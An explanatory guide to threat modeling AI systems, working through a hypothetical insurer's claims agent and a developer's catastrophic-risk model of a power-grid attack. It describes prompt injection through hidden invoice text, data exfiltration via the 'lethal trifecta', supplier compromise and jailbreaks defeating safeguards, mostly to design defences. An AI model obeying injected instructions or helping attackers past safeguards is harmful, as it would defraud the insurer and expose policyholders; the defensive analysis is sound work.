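Untrusted input is the criterion teams are most likely to misjudge, because a tool that only employees use can look safe even when outsiders wrote much of what the model reads. This can happen with a tool that summarises customer complaints or a search tool that indexes suppliers' PDFs. It is useful to ask who wrote the text, since it often wasn't the person who opened it.

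Access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and the power to act matter most in combination. A system that can only sort strangers' emails into folders offers an attacker very little. If it can also make payments, an attacker has a reason to send it instructions. Sensitive data is much more exposed when the same system reads untrusted text and can send messages out, because an attacker can then both give instructions and receive the results. An organisation could reasonably require an assessment of any system that reads outside text and has the power to act, regardless of the amounts of money involved.

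A small harm can be important if it is hard to reverse. The insurer can correct and apologize for a letter that wrongly refuses a claim. But it may never recover $480 from an account that a fraudster has already emptied, and it cannot undo the disclosure of someone's diagnosis to a stranger.

OpenAI's "net new" test would let a team leave out a risk the insurer needs to assess. People sent insurers forged invoices long before language models existed, so the team could correctly argue that the agent creates no new kind of harm. But the insurer still has to know whether its new system pays forged invoices.

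Almost any useful agent will meet at least one of these criteria. This would be a serious fault if every assessment had to be long, but an organisation can decide separately how much a team has to write.

### What a deployer can take from the developer

The Californian and European rules apply to model developers. According to Wharton, SB 53 covers those who train, or begin to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and a "large" developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU Code's safety chapter covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and expressly excludes AI systems built on those models. Building a claims agent on someone else's model does not by itself make the insurer a developer under SB 53 or a provider under the EU chapter.

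The insurer would waste effort by repeating the developer's work. It has no biologists to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and it could learn more from the developer's published results than from a week of questioning the model without that expertise. If the insurer doesn't hold a copy of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model), it can also rely on the developer to protect them.

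Before relying on a developer's finding, the insurer should check what it covers. The developer may have tested a different version of the model, or tested it with safeguards that are switched off for the insurer's account. It may also have used a very high threshold. OpenAI's, for example, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a finding that a model falls below it doesn't show whether an email can trick a claims agent into paying out $500. The document should record the model version, the date of the assessment and the threshold.

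Some of the developer's safety arguments depend on how the deployer uses the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several kinds of claim that could support a decision to deploy, and the insurer could undo at least three of them:

- OpenAI might argue that a model cannot act harmfully because it lacks the means to act. An insurer that connects the model to a payment system has supplied some.
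- It might argue that only trusted people have access. If the trusted customer is the insurer, anyone who knows the claims address now has access as well.
- It might rely on monitoring to catch malicious users. To the developer, thousands of policyholders may look like one business customer, so the insurer may have to do the part of the monitoring that connects a message to a person.

The deployer therefore has to redo any analysis that depends on its own inputs, data, tools, permissions or users. In practice, this is nearly all of the security analysis and a small part of the catastrophic risk analysis. That small part is mainly whether the product gives people a new way to reach a dangerous capability or gives the model a new way to act.

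A deployer can also rely less on the developer's risk assessments once the model has been trained further. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning (further training on new examples) among the changes that can make its earlier reports no longer applicable. It also says that fine-tuned versions of a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. An insurer that fine-tunes the model on old claims probably isn't making it better at biology. The insurer should still ask the developer whether the published results hold, and retest whether the model follows instructions hidden in invoices.

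### The record for the claims agent

The insurer can now apply the criteria. Suppose the agent answers customers by choosing from a set of approved letters and filling in the claim number, the amount and a reason from a list. It cannot run code or browse the web. The record might look like this:

| Risk | Decision | Grounds | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud through emails and attachments | Include | Strangers write the input, and the agent can pay up to $1 million a day | A person approves every payment |
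| Honest mistakes in payments | Include | The same power to pay, with no attacker needed | A person approves every payment |
| Disclosure of policyholders' data | Include | The agent reads medical details and sends letters outside the company | It loses access to the data |
| Corruption of policy records | Exclude | Its database account can only read, and a tester confirmed this | It gains permission to write |
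| Theft of the model's weights | Exclude | Only the developer holds them | The insurer runs its own copy |
| Poisoned training data | Exclude for the insurer | The insurer does no training, and the developer answers for its own | The insurer trains the model on past claims |
| Help with weapons | Exclude | Customers receive only approved letters | The agent writes free text |
| Large-scale cyberattacks by the agent | Exclude | It has no tool for running code or reaching other systems | It gets such a tool |
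| Harmful manipulation of the public | Exclude | It sends only approved letters to individual claimants | It writes its own messages |

The agent's own payments cannot plausibly add up to $1 billion, the financial half of the Californian threshold. The agent would have to pay the $500 maximum on every email for 1,000 days, a total of two million payments, and the insurer would notice well before then.

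The insurer can exclude weapons risks because the claims agent's letters contain no free text. If the agent wrote free text, a customer could ask it about pathogens and might get an answer. The insurer would then depend on the developer's model assessment and safeguards, and would have to check that both applied to its account. It could fairly argue that the agent adds little risk because the customer could ask a public chatbot the same question, but this argument is weaker if the chatbot has monitoring that the agent lacks.

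The exclusion for cyberattacks holds even if the underlying model is capable of them. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. An insurer using such a model could not justify the exclusion by saying the model lacks this ability. The exclusion would depend entirely on withholding the tools, so a later request to let the agent run even a small script on spreadsheets would need a new assessment.

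Some risks belong in another review. For example, the agent might refuse valid claims more often when the claimant writes poor English. This is a serious problem, but the security criteria don't cover it and the security reviewer may know little about it. If a risk is marked "out of scope", the record should name whoever is assessing it, because everyone may otherwise assume that someone else is doing so.

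Each exclusion also needs a name and a date. A short reason is enough for most of them. For example, a reviewer doesn't need two pages on why the risk of building nuclear weapons doesn't apply to a claims agent.

### Risks that are on nobody's list

A written list of risks helps teams decide what to assess, but it may also lead them to stop looking for risks that aren't on it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A risk can be dangerous before anyone has named it, and it can remain hard to measure for years afterward. SaferAI gave most companies near-zero scores for finding unknown risks, which suggests that the objection applies well beyond OpenAI.

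Companies can also remove a known risk from the list. In the same essay, Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for dropping persuasion altogether rather than at least keeping it among the Research Categories. OpenAI argued partly that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz agrees, but denies that this excuses the company from assessing its own models. He seems right on that point, because a company could keep studying a risk even after deciding not to block launches over it.

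The usual response is to keep the list and add an open category, with regular reviews that can move risks between the two. OpenAI's Research Categories are a partial version of this, since OpenAI reviews them and can promote them to full tracking. But all five are named, so they only cover risks that somebody has already thought of. A fully open category requires a search for risks that nobody has identified yet. SaferAI's criteria include open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make a system cause harm without working from a list of harms.

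The insurer could do this on a small scale by having two people from outside the team spend half a day looking for serious harm the system could cause that none of the existing criteria covers. They might realise that a fraudster could submit hundreds of small, slightly different claims to learn which ones the agent pays, and then sell that information. This would not require a large payment, a hidden instruction in an email or a leak of personal data. If the same idea came up for the insurer's next two agents, the security staff could turn it into a criterion.

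An open category can easily end up with every team writing "none identified". Reviewers can't test whether that is true, but they can ask who looked, for how long, and which ideas they rejected. An entry that lists four rejected ideas is more credible than an empty one, though teams can invent rejected ideas too.

The date of the next review should be as testable as the criteria. OpenAI says in the *Preparedness Framework* that it updates its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant, but it would be hard to hold the company to that. In the governance framework, it commits to an assessment at least every 12 months and lists factors that could inform one, such as changes in model capabilities or incidents elsewhere in the industry. A year is a long time at the current pace of AI development, so the insurer should copy the 12-month deadline and also let a serious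 incident at another company prompt an earlier review.

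## Writing the threat model for attacks on the deployed system

The insurer's criteria left three security risks to assess: payment fraud, payment mistakes, and disclosure of policyholders' data. The team now works out how each could happen in this system, what would prevent it, and how to check that the prevention works.

### Describing the system

Defining the scope as "the claims agent" is too vague, because the agent's behaviour depends on several parts that change separately. The scope statement should give the exact version of the model, the version of the insurer's instructions to it, the tools it can call and the date, so that readers can match each test result to the version it came from. It should also list what the team left out, such as the bank's systems and the developer's training of the model, and who covers each.

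Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it operates, rather than the simplified version in the design documents, so someone should compare the threat model's description of the system with the live settings. For example, a payment account with a $5,000 limit, left over from a pilot, might not appear in any design document.

The data flow diagram comes next, and for an agent it helps to know that a language model cannot pay anyone by itself. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that software around the model, the agent wrapper, sends it the text and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request, the wrapper carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model has what it needs. The claims agent's flows are:

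1. A customer's email and attachments arrive in the inbox.
2. Conversion software turns the attachments into text.
3. The wrapper sends that text, the insurer's instructions and the policy details to the developer's model.
4. The model returns a request to look up a policy, make a payment or send a letter.
5. The wrapper queries the policy database and gets a record back.
6. The wrapper sends a payment order to the payment check, which refuses it or passes it to the bank.
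7. The wrapper fills in an approved letter and sends it.
8. The wrapper writes each step to the log.

The first flow crosses a trust boundary because anyone can send an email, and the third because customers' data leaves the company. Teams can easily miss the boundary at the fourth, since many drawings show the model and the wrapper as one box labelled "agent". Once the model has read a stranger's attachment, its next request may follow the stranger's instructions, so the dotted line belongs between the model's reply and the wrapper. Microsoft also treats the assembly of the model's input as a security boundary. At the insurer, this step puts a fraudster's words and a policyholder's record in the same text.

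### Assets, actors and permissions

The team should list the log that shows who caused a payment as an asset, along with money and policyholders' records. Microsoft suggests also asking which actions the system should never take. The insurer might decide that the agent must never pay into an account that isn't on the policyholder's file, and must never send one policyholder's details to another. These rules are more useful than a general aim of protecting customers because a tester can try to make the agent break them.

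For the threat actors, Rescorla lists five parts of an AI deployment that may have reason to distrust one another: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the external data they supply and the external systems it reaches. Without this list, a team worried about fraudsters might forget that the developer receives every email the agent processes. The insurer should also add its own employees, some of whom can read the log, and the agent itself.

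The team then compares what each tool needs to do with what its account allows.

| Tool | What the job needs | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Policy database | Read the policy of the customer who is claiming | Read every policy |
| Payments | Pay small, covered claims into the account on file | Pay up to $500 into any account, any number of times |
| Letters | Send an approved letter to the claimant's address on file | Send an approved letter to any address |

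*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives two relevant examples of excessive permissions. One is a tool that only needs to read a database but uses an account that can also change and delete records. The insurer has avoided that. The other is a tool that works for one user but can access every user's files, which is how the claims agent reads policies. Each difference between the second and third columns is a threat the team has found without consulting a catalogue, and narrowing the permission would not limit what honest customers can do.

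### What each threat catalogue is good for

A team can use catalogues of known threats to find attacks it would otherwise miss. Five of these catalogues are relevant to the claims agent, and they overlap a good deal.

STRIDE still suits the conventional parts of the system: the mailbox, the database, the log and the connection to the bank. It is weaker on attacks that become serious only when they span several parts, because the team examines one element at a time. Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that an agent makes this weakness worse, because the model's output determines at run time which trust boundaries the agent crosses.

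MAESTRO, the framework they recommend, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents and services. The team looks for attacks that start in one layer and do damage in another. In a sample agent, Leath and Huang traced a path from a user's message, through the model's choice of tool, to commands on the host machine. Several gaps along that path looked minor on their own. At the insurer, the equivalent path runs from an attachment, through the model's request, to a payment.

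Following the whole path is good advice, but there is little evidence for MAESTRO itself. Leath and Huang were describing a scanner they had built and did not compare its results with a competent analyst's. The layers can also be hard to apply. For example, Leath and Huang place a tool's effects on outside systems in layer 4 in one passage and describe that layer as deployment infrastructure in another. The labels may be more useful to a team whose agents pass work to one another than to a team with a single agent, which can trace the path without them.

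MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026, release 2026.07) catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), it draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. ATLAS is most useful for turning a vague entry such as "someone manipulates the agent" into a sequence of steps. A step shared by several sequences is a good place for a defence. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS this way on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to identify the techniques that attackers depend on. At the insurer, for example, every theft through the agent requires a payment order. ATLAS covers adversaries, so it won't help much with honest mistakes, but Kressel and colleagues note that accidents can have similar consequences and need attention too.

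OWASP publishes two ranked lists, one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for agents. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media, its entries are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and poor handling of the model's output. A team can use the ranking to check quickly that it hasn't missed a whole category. But the list treats the model as one component inside an application. Its project leads direct anyone whose model has tools and memory to the list for agents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

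The second list is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced in December 2025. Five entries clearly apply to the claims agent: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, a compromised supply chain, and exploitation of people's trust in the agent. The last covers a clerk who approves a bad payment because the agent explained it well. Memory poisoning would matter if the agent remembered earlier emails, and insecure messages between agents if there were more than one. The remaining entries are code execution, cascading failures and rogue agents, and the team should record why it thinks each does or doesn't apply.

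For a small system, working through all five catalogues would produce many duplicate threats. The insurer's team could apply STRIDE to the diagram, check the result against OWASP's list for agents, and use ATLAS to write out the steps of the worst threats.

### Three methods on one company's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested threat modeling methods on a system quite similar to the claims agent. It belonged to a small or medium-sized company, read customers' emails and PDF attachments, and generated market reports for them using language models. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

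The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, and chose three methods designed for generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE-based lists of threats to groups of assets such as data and models.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on three targets: datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and partly automates the search, using ATLAS and another OWASP resource.

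They applied each method to the four processes that used language models and to the data flowing in and out. They then matched the threats to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
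| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Of the nine categories that applied, the researchers found three with the first method and four with each of the others. They considered ThreatFinderAI's support the broadest, although it covered the same four categories as ADMIn. The five categories they could not find with any method are more worrying, because they include excessive agency and supply chain risks, which now rank third and fourth on OWASP's 2026 list. The insurer can cover both by hand, using the permissions table above and a list of every outside company and software package the agent depends on.

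Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven dimensions. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all of them, including the effort of regular use. Every method scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. The developers thought prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure were the most valuable findings. To adopt a method, they wanted templates, short training, clear ownership and a link to their existing ticketing system.

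The survey is weak evidence about how the methods would work in practice, because the seven respondents had read a report on the results and had not applied the methods themselves. The coverage results come from one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP category. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have made the methods look slightly worse. Because coverage was measured against OWASP's list, a team could also score perfectly by copying out its ten headings. The study is therefore better evidence of gaps in the methods' catalogues than of which method leads to a safer system.

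Some of the gaps reflect a difference between the systems that researchers study and those that companies run. *Towards more practical threat models in artificial intelligence security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite, had already argued for closing this gap between research and practice. Four of the eight methods in the literature review were for traditional machine learning systems. ADMIn was not, but one of its three parts covers attacks on models, which had little relevance to a company that used someone else's model. The insurer also uses someone else's model, so it needs an analysis of what the agent may do with a stranger's email much more than a long analysis of training.

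### Ranking by expected loss or by reach

The traditional way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. This works well for frequent events with good records. Suppose the insurer expects 60 automatic payments a day, or 21,900 a year, and in a pilot the agent overpaid one customer in 50 by an average of $100. Honest mistakes would then cost about $44,000 a year.

The team knows the impact of hidden instructions in attachments but not their likelihood. Before any mitigation, the agent could pay out $1 million in a day. If the chance of that happening in a year is one in 20, the expected loss is $50,000 and the threat ranks above honest mistakes. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and the threat falls near the bottom. The team has no data to show which estimate is right, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on a guess.

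Public incident records are weak evidence of how likely an attack is. For its 2026 list of the top ten LLM risks, OWASP weighted practitioners' votes at 75% and data from 6,639 real incidents at 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the data could look the same if practitioners overrated the threat. Either way, an insurer that has not yet built its defences can't assume it will be attacked as rarely, or as unsuccessfully, as companies that have.

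The alternative is to rank threats by what an attacker could reach if the model were fooled. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of this kind. Researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally. One injected instruction can make such an agent collect the data and send it out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of these properties without human approval, but requires human involvement if it has all three.

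The claims agent has all three. Restricting it to approved letters limits its external communication but doesn't remove it, because a letter still contains an amount and a reason. Under Meta's rule, the insurer should keep a person involved. If the team wants to let some payments through automatically, it should say that this departs from the rule and explain which limits replace the person.

Ranking by reach avoids guessing how often attackers will try, but it can misjudge some threats. An agent that reads invoices from strangers and can pay them, but has no private data, satisfies the Rule of Two and could still pay many forged invoices. Ranking by reach also makes a compromised supplier look like the worst threat to almost any system, however hard the compromise would be, because the supplier's software can often access everything. And it underrates small, frequent losses that need no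 attacker. Misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong but believable output, ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' votes and near the top in the incident data.

The insurer could reasonably rank attacks by reach and rank honest mistakes by expected loss, then compare the two lists by the largest loss each threat could cause before someone steps in. Likelihood can still guide the choice of response. Microsoft suggests automated controls for frequent failures, while people can handle rare but severe ones. A team that can afford only a few safeguards can also rank the safeguards. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks security controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one could reduce. RAND presents the ranking as a starting point, because an organisation's threats and existing controls may differ.

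### Five finished rows

The central mitigation in the insurer's document is the payment check, which runs outside the model. This follows the advice of OWASP's project leads to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The check refuses any payment that the policy doesn't cover or that would go to an account not on file. It also stops automatic payments for the day once they total $20,000. A normal day of 60 payments averaging $250 would total $15,000, so the limit leaves some room for busy days.

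The full document would have more rows than these five, and the test results are as invented as the insurer.

| Threat | Mitigation | Test and result | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Prompt injection.** Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent approve a claim that the policy doesn't cover. | Built: the payment check compares every order with the policy. | 300 invoices with hidden instructions: the model obeyed 4, and the check refused all 4. 60 uncovered orders sent straight to the check: it refused all 60. | Payments engineer | The agent may still pay a false claim of a kind that the policy covers. |
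| **2. Disclosure.** A sender quotes another customer's claim number and receives that customer's details. | Built: the database returns only the records that match the sender's registered address, and letters go only to the address on file. | 100 emails quoting other customers' claim numbers: the agent sent no details. | Database administrator | Anyone who controls a policyholder's mailbox can read that policyholder's letters. |
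| **3. Misuse of the payment tool.** A policyholder splits a $3,000 repair into seven invoices, each under $500. | Built: after two automatic payments on a policy in 90 days, a clerk decides. | 20 split repairs: the third and later invoices went to a clerk every time. | Payments engineer | A dishonest policyholder can take up to $1,000 per policy every 90 days. |
| **4. Compromised supplier.** A malicious update to a library in the wrapper reads claims or orders payments. | Built: updates wait seven days, and the wrapper can connect only to listed addresses. Planned: the payment check moves to its own server. | A harmless package that tries to send data out and bypass the payment check: not yet run. A clerk confirms every payment until the system passes. | Platform engineer | The attacker could read claims as they pass through and order payments up to the daily limit. |
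| **5. Honest mistake.** The agent reads $48.00 on a faint receipt as $480.00. | Built: separate software also reads the total, and a clerk decides if the two differ. | 500 old receipts with known totals: 2 overpayments, against a limit of 5 set beforehand. | Claims operations manager | Overpayments continue at roughly $9,000 a year. |

A reader can trace each threat in these rows to its mitigation, the test of that mitigation and the test's result. The fourth row shows where that chain is incomplete and what the insurer will do in the meantime.

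The first row needs two tests because the model and the payment check fail in different ways. The model's behaviour varies, so only repeated trials can estimate how often an attack works. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 trials without a success would still be consistent with a success rate of about 1%. That estimate is optimistic, because a real attacker would also keep rewording the instruction. The payment check is fixed code, and a tester can send it the orders that the model would send after a successful attack, so the insurer should rely mostly on the result of that test.

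A list of approved accounts offers little protection if an attacker can change it. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding agent that automatically approved commands on a list. An attacker who tampered with the environment in which those commands ran could use them to do something else, and the automatic approval made the attack easier. The insurer would have a similar weakness if a fraudster could change the bank account recorded for a policyholder and then submit a claim. The payment check could refer any payment to a clerk for review if the account had changed in the previous 30 days.

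Clerks need some protection too, because a persuasive but wrong explanation may be enough to get their approval if they see only the agent's summary. They should see the original invoice and the policy terms first.

The seven-day wait in the fourth row would help against only some supplier attacks. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach language models, was publicly available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A company that waited a week would have avoided it. The wait would probably not have helped with postmark-mcp, a connector for AI agents, because its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. A longer wait would delay urgent security fixes, so the platform engineer needs a way to make exceptions. The connection limits and the separate server are there for malicious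 updates that get through.

### Assumptions and residual risk

The mitigations depend on facts that the team has not tested or cannot control. The document should list these with the consequence of each being wrong and the person who confirms it. For the claims agent, the most important are probably:

- **The developer won't change the model version without notice.** If this is false, the results in rows 1 and 5 may no longer hold. The platform engineer checks the contract and the version recorded in the log.
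- **The bank accepts payment orders only from the payment check.** If this is false, a compromised wrapper could ignore every limit. The payments engineer confirms it with the bank.
- **The developer doesn't train its models on the insurer's emails.** If this is false, the insurer has to assume that a model now contains policyholders' medical details. Kressel and colleagues warn that someone may be able to extract sensitive information from a model that has changed after exposure to it. The insurer's lawyer confirms the contract terms.

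The team should link each assumption to the rows it affects. They can probably delete an assumption that affects no row, unless they have forgotten a threat.

The last part is the residual risk, which the head of claims must be able to understand without reading the rest. It should tell that person what they are accepting, which a rating such as "low" does not do. For example, it could say: "If an attacker fools the agent, we could lose up to $20,000 a day in automatic payments until someone notices. We expect to overpay honest customers by about $9,000 a year. We cannot reliably detect a forged invoice for a repair that the policy would cover. If an attacker compromises our software supplier, they may read customers' medical details, and we could not undo that."

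Alongside the $20,000 daily limit, the threat model should state how long an attack could go unnoticed. The insurer might lose one or two days' worth of payments if a clerk reviews them every morning, but it could lose about $600,000 if nobody checks until the accounts close at the end of the month.

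## Writing the threat model for catastrophic harm

The largest loss in the insurer's security document is about $600,000, from a month of undetected theft. A catastrophic threat model covers harm more than a thousand times larger, and most of the victims will have had no dealings with the company that built the system. Its author has to start from someone who could cause the harm, rather than from the system's diagram as the claims team did. The author then works through everything that person would have to do and asks how much easier the AI system makes each step.

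Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, separate techniques by their "effect on model" and their "effect on world". Hidden text in an invoice affects the model, while help with an attack on a power grid affects the world. Ee and colleagues wanted a catalogue of misuse techniques to go with MITRE's catalogue of attacks on models, but with limited public access because attackers would find it useful too. For the same reason, individual threat models should explain why a step is hard without explaining how to do it.

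### The parts of the document

The insurer has already excluded these risks, so this example is from the threat model of the company that developed the insurer's model. Suppose the developer also sells the model as a general assistant that writes and runs code, and worries that criminals will use it to attack a power grid. The developer's threat model might contain these entries, in which all the numbers are invented.

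| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and resources | A criminal group with five competent programmers, $300,000 and no expert in power equipment |
| Harm | A regional blackout of several days, costing about $2 billion |
| Steps | Enter the power company's office network, cross to the network that controls equipment, make the equipment fail, delay the repair |
| Step that now stops most actors | Making the equipment fail, because few people know how it works |
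| What the model adds | It supplies some of that knowledge, and it encourages groups that would not otherwise have tried |
| Safeguards | The model refuses such requests, a separate filter blocks suspicious answers, and staff close accounts |
| Evidence | A trial with and without the model on a simulated plant, and attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards |
| Finding that would change the conclusion | More than 28% of would-be attackers get past the safeguards |

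The entry for the actor has to be specific. A model that teaches programmers about power equipment may help them greatly but be no help to a government agency that already employs the experts. If the document only mentions "malicious actors", nobody can design a trial because it's unclear whom to recruit.

Most of the analysis should go into the step that stops most actors. If the group already gets into office networks half the time, a model that writes perfect deceptive emails can at most double the group's overall chance of success. If only 2% of groups that get far enough can make the equipment fail, help with that step could multiply their chance of success by up to fifty.

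The choice of safeguards also depends on the path. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard of the time had to stop. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the weapons threat models involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards on many questions) was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model was. A reader who thinks Anthropic was wrong about theft can see which assumption to dispute.

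The final entry should be as testable as a risk criterion and describe something the team could realistically observe.

### Expected harm with and without the model

The calculation itself is short:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The team estimates the chance of success twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. Each estimate is the product of the chances of completing each step, counting only the groups that reach that step.

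| | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| Enter the office network | 50% | 50% |
| Cross to the control network | 20% | 20% |
| Make the equipment fail | 2% | 10% |
| Delay the repair | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Harm per success | $2 billion | $2 billion |
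| **Expected harm per year** | **$20 million** | **$200 million** |

Without safeguards, the model adds $180 million a year in harm, and a blackout that would have happened about once a century happens about once a decade. If one would-be attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, the added harm falls to $18 million a year. A developer that decided beforehand not to release a model that adds more than $50 million a year could release this one. The added harm would exceed that limit if more than about 28% of attackers got past the safeguards, since 28% of $180 million is about $50 million, so the developer's testers can check whether the rate stays below 28%.

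The table leaves out defenders, who can also use AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites automated cyber defence as one reason not to recommend its costlier security levels for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. If better defence halved the chance of an attacker crossing to the control network, the $180 million would fall to $80 million. But a power company may take years to replace old equipment, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

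An average can also hide how safeguards fail. "One attacker in ten gets past" might mean that the safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers every year, or that they stop everybody for nine years and nobody in the tenth, when somebody publishes a jailbreak. The expected harm is the same, but in the second case a test in a typical year would find no problem. A safeguard can also be switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months.

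### What a tenfold error does

All of these inputs are uncertain, so the team should find out how much each one matters. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the safeguards stay in place.

| Input | Original value | Changed value | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | $18 million |
| Chance of making the equipment fail, without the model | 2% | 0.2% | $20 million |
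| Extra attempts that the model prompts | 10 | 100 | $108 million |
| Harm per success | $2 billion | $20 billion | $180 million |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 10% | 100% | $180 million |
| Chance of making the equipment fail, with the model | 10% | 100% | $198 million |

If unaided groups are one-tenth as likely to make the equipment fail as the team assumed, the result hardly changes, so the team can stop researching that input. Each of the other changes would put the model over the $50 million limit.

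The team then has to work out which of those inputs it can check. Hired testers can attack the safeguards within weeks, and a trial can measure how much the model helps with the equipment. The team can't use a trial to measure how many new groups will be tempted to try, because that depends on what criminals hear about the model and what else they could be doing. It will have to estimate that number as a range and watch for signs that the range was too low.

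Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the estimated harm per success and the estimated share of attackers getting through are both ten times too low, the added harm is $1.8 billion a year. The person approving the release could not tell this from a single figure of $18 million.

### How threat models set capability thresholds

To avoid repeating the whole calculation for every new model, a developer can set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability at which it must add safeguards. Anthropic says its original 2023 policy was built on "if-then" commitments of this kind.

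In the power grid example, a model without safeguards reaches the $50 million limit if it raises the chance of making the equipment fail from 2% to 3.5%, assuming it also prompts the ten extra attempts. This threshold is precise but impractical to test, because reliably telling 3.5% from 2% would take a trial with well over a thousand people in each group, all with the right skills and none with the wrong ones. Developers therefore mostly test something easier that they expect to change along with the real risk, such as whether the model can complete parts of the task by itself.

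Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each of its "Critical Capability Levels" at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them. Its evaluations test the scenarios from the threat modeling. It also sets a lower alert threshold, which should give warning if a model approaches the critical level between full assessments. It tries to test each model with suitable software and computing power, because a model can do more inside a well-built product than in a plain chat window.

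METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds. The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Only some companies evaluated autonomous replication, advanced persuasion, or deception by the model. The comparison dates from December 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the versions it used.

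The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons differ mainly in whom the model helps. The OpenAI and Microsoft entries below come from METR's comparison.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
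| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Work that would otherwise take one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
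| Microsoft, "High" | An expert, or someone of medium skill | A novel threat for the expert, a known one for the other |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the closest of these to a complete threat model. It includes the team's resources, the shortage of expertise that now stops such teams, and a scale of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the formula because it concerns expected harm, but the framework does not quantify "severe". The company also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outsider who disagreed with a result would find it hard to show where the company went wrong.

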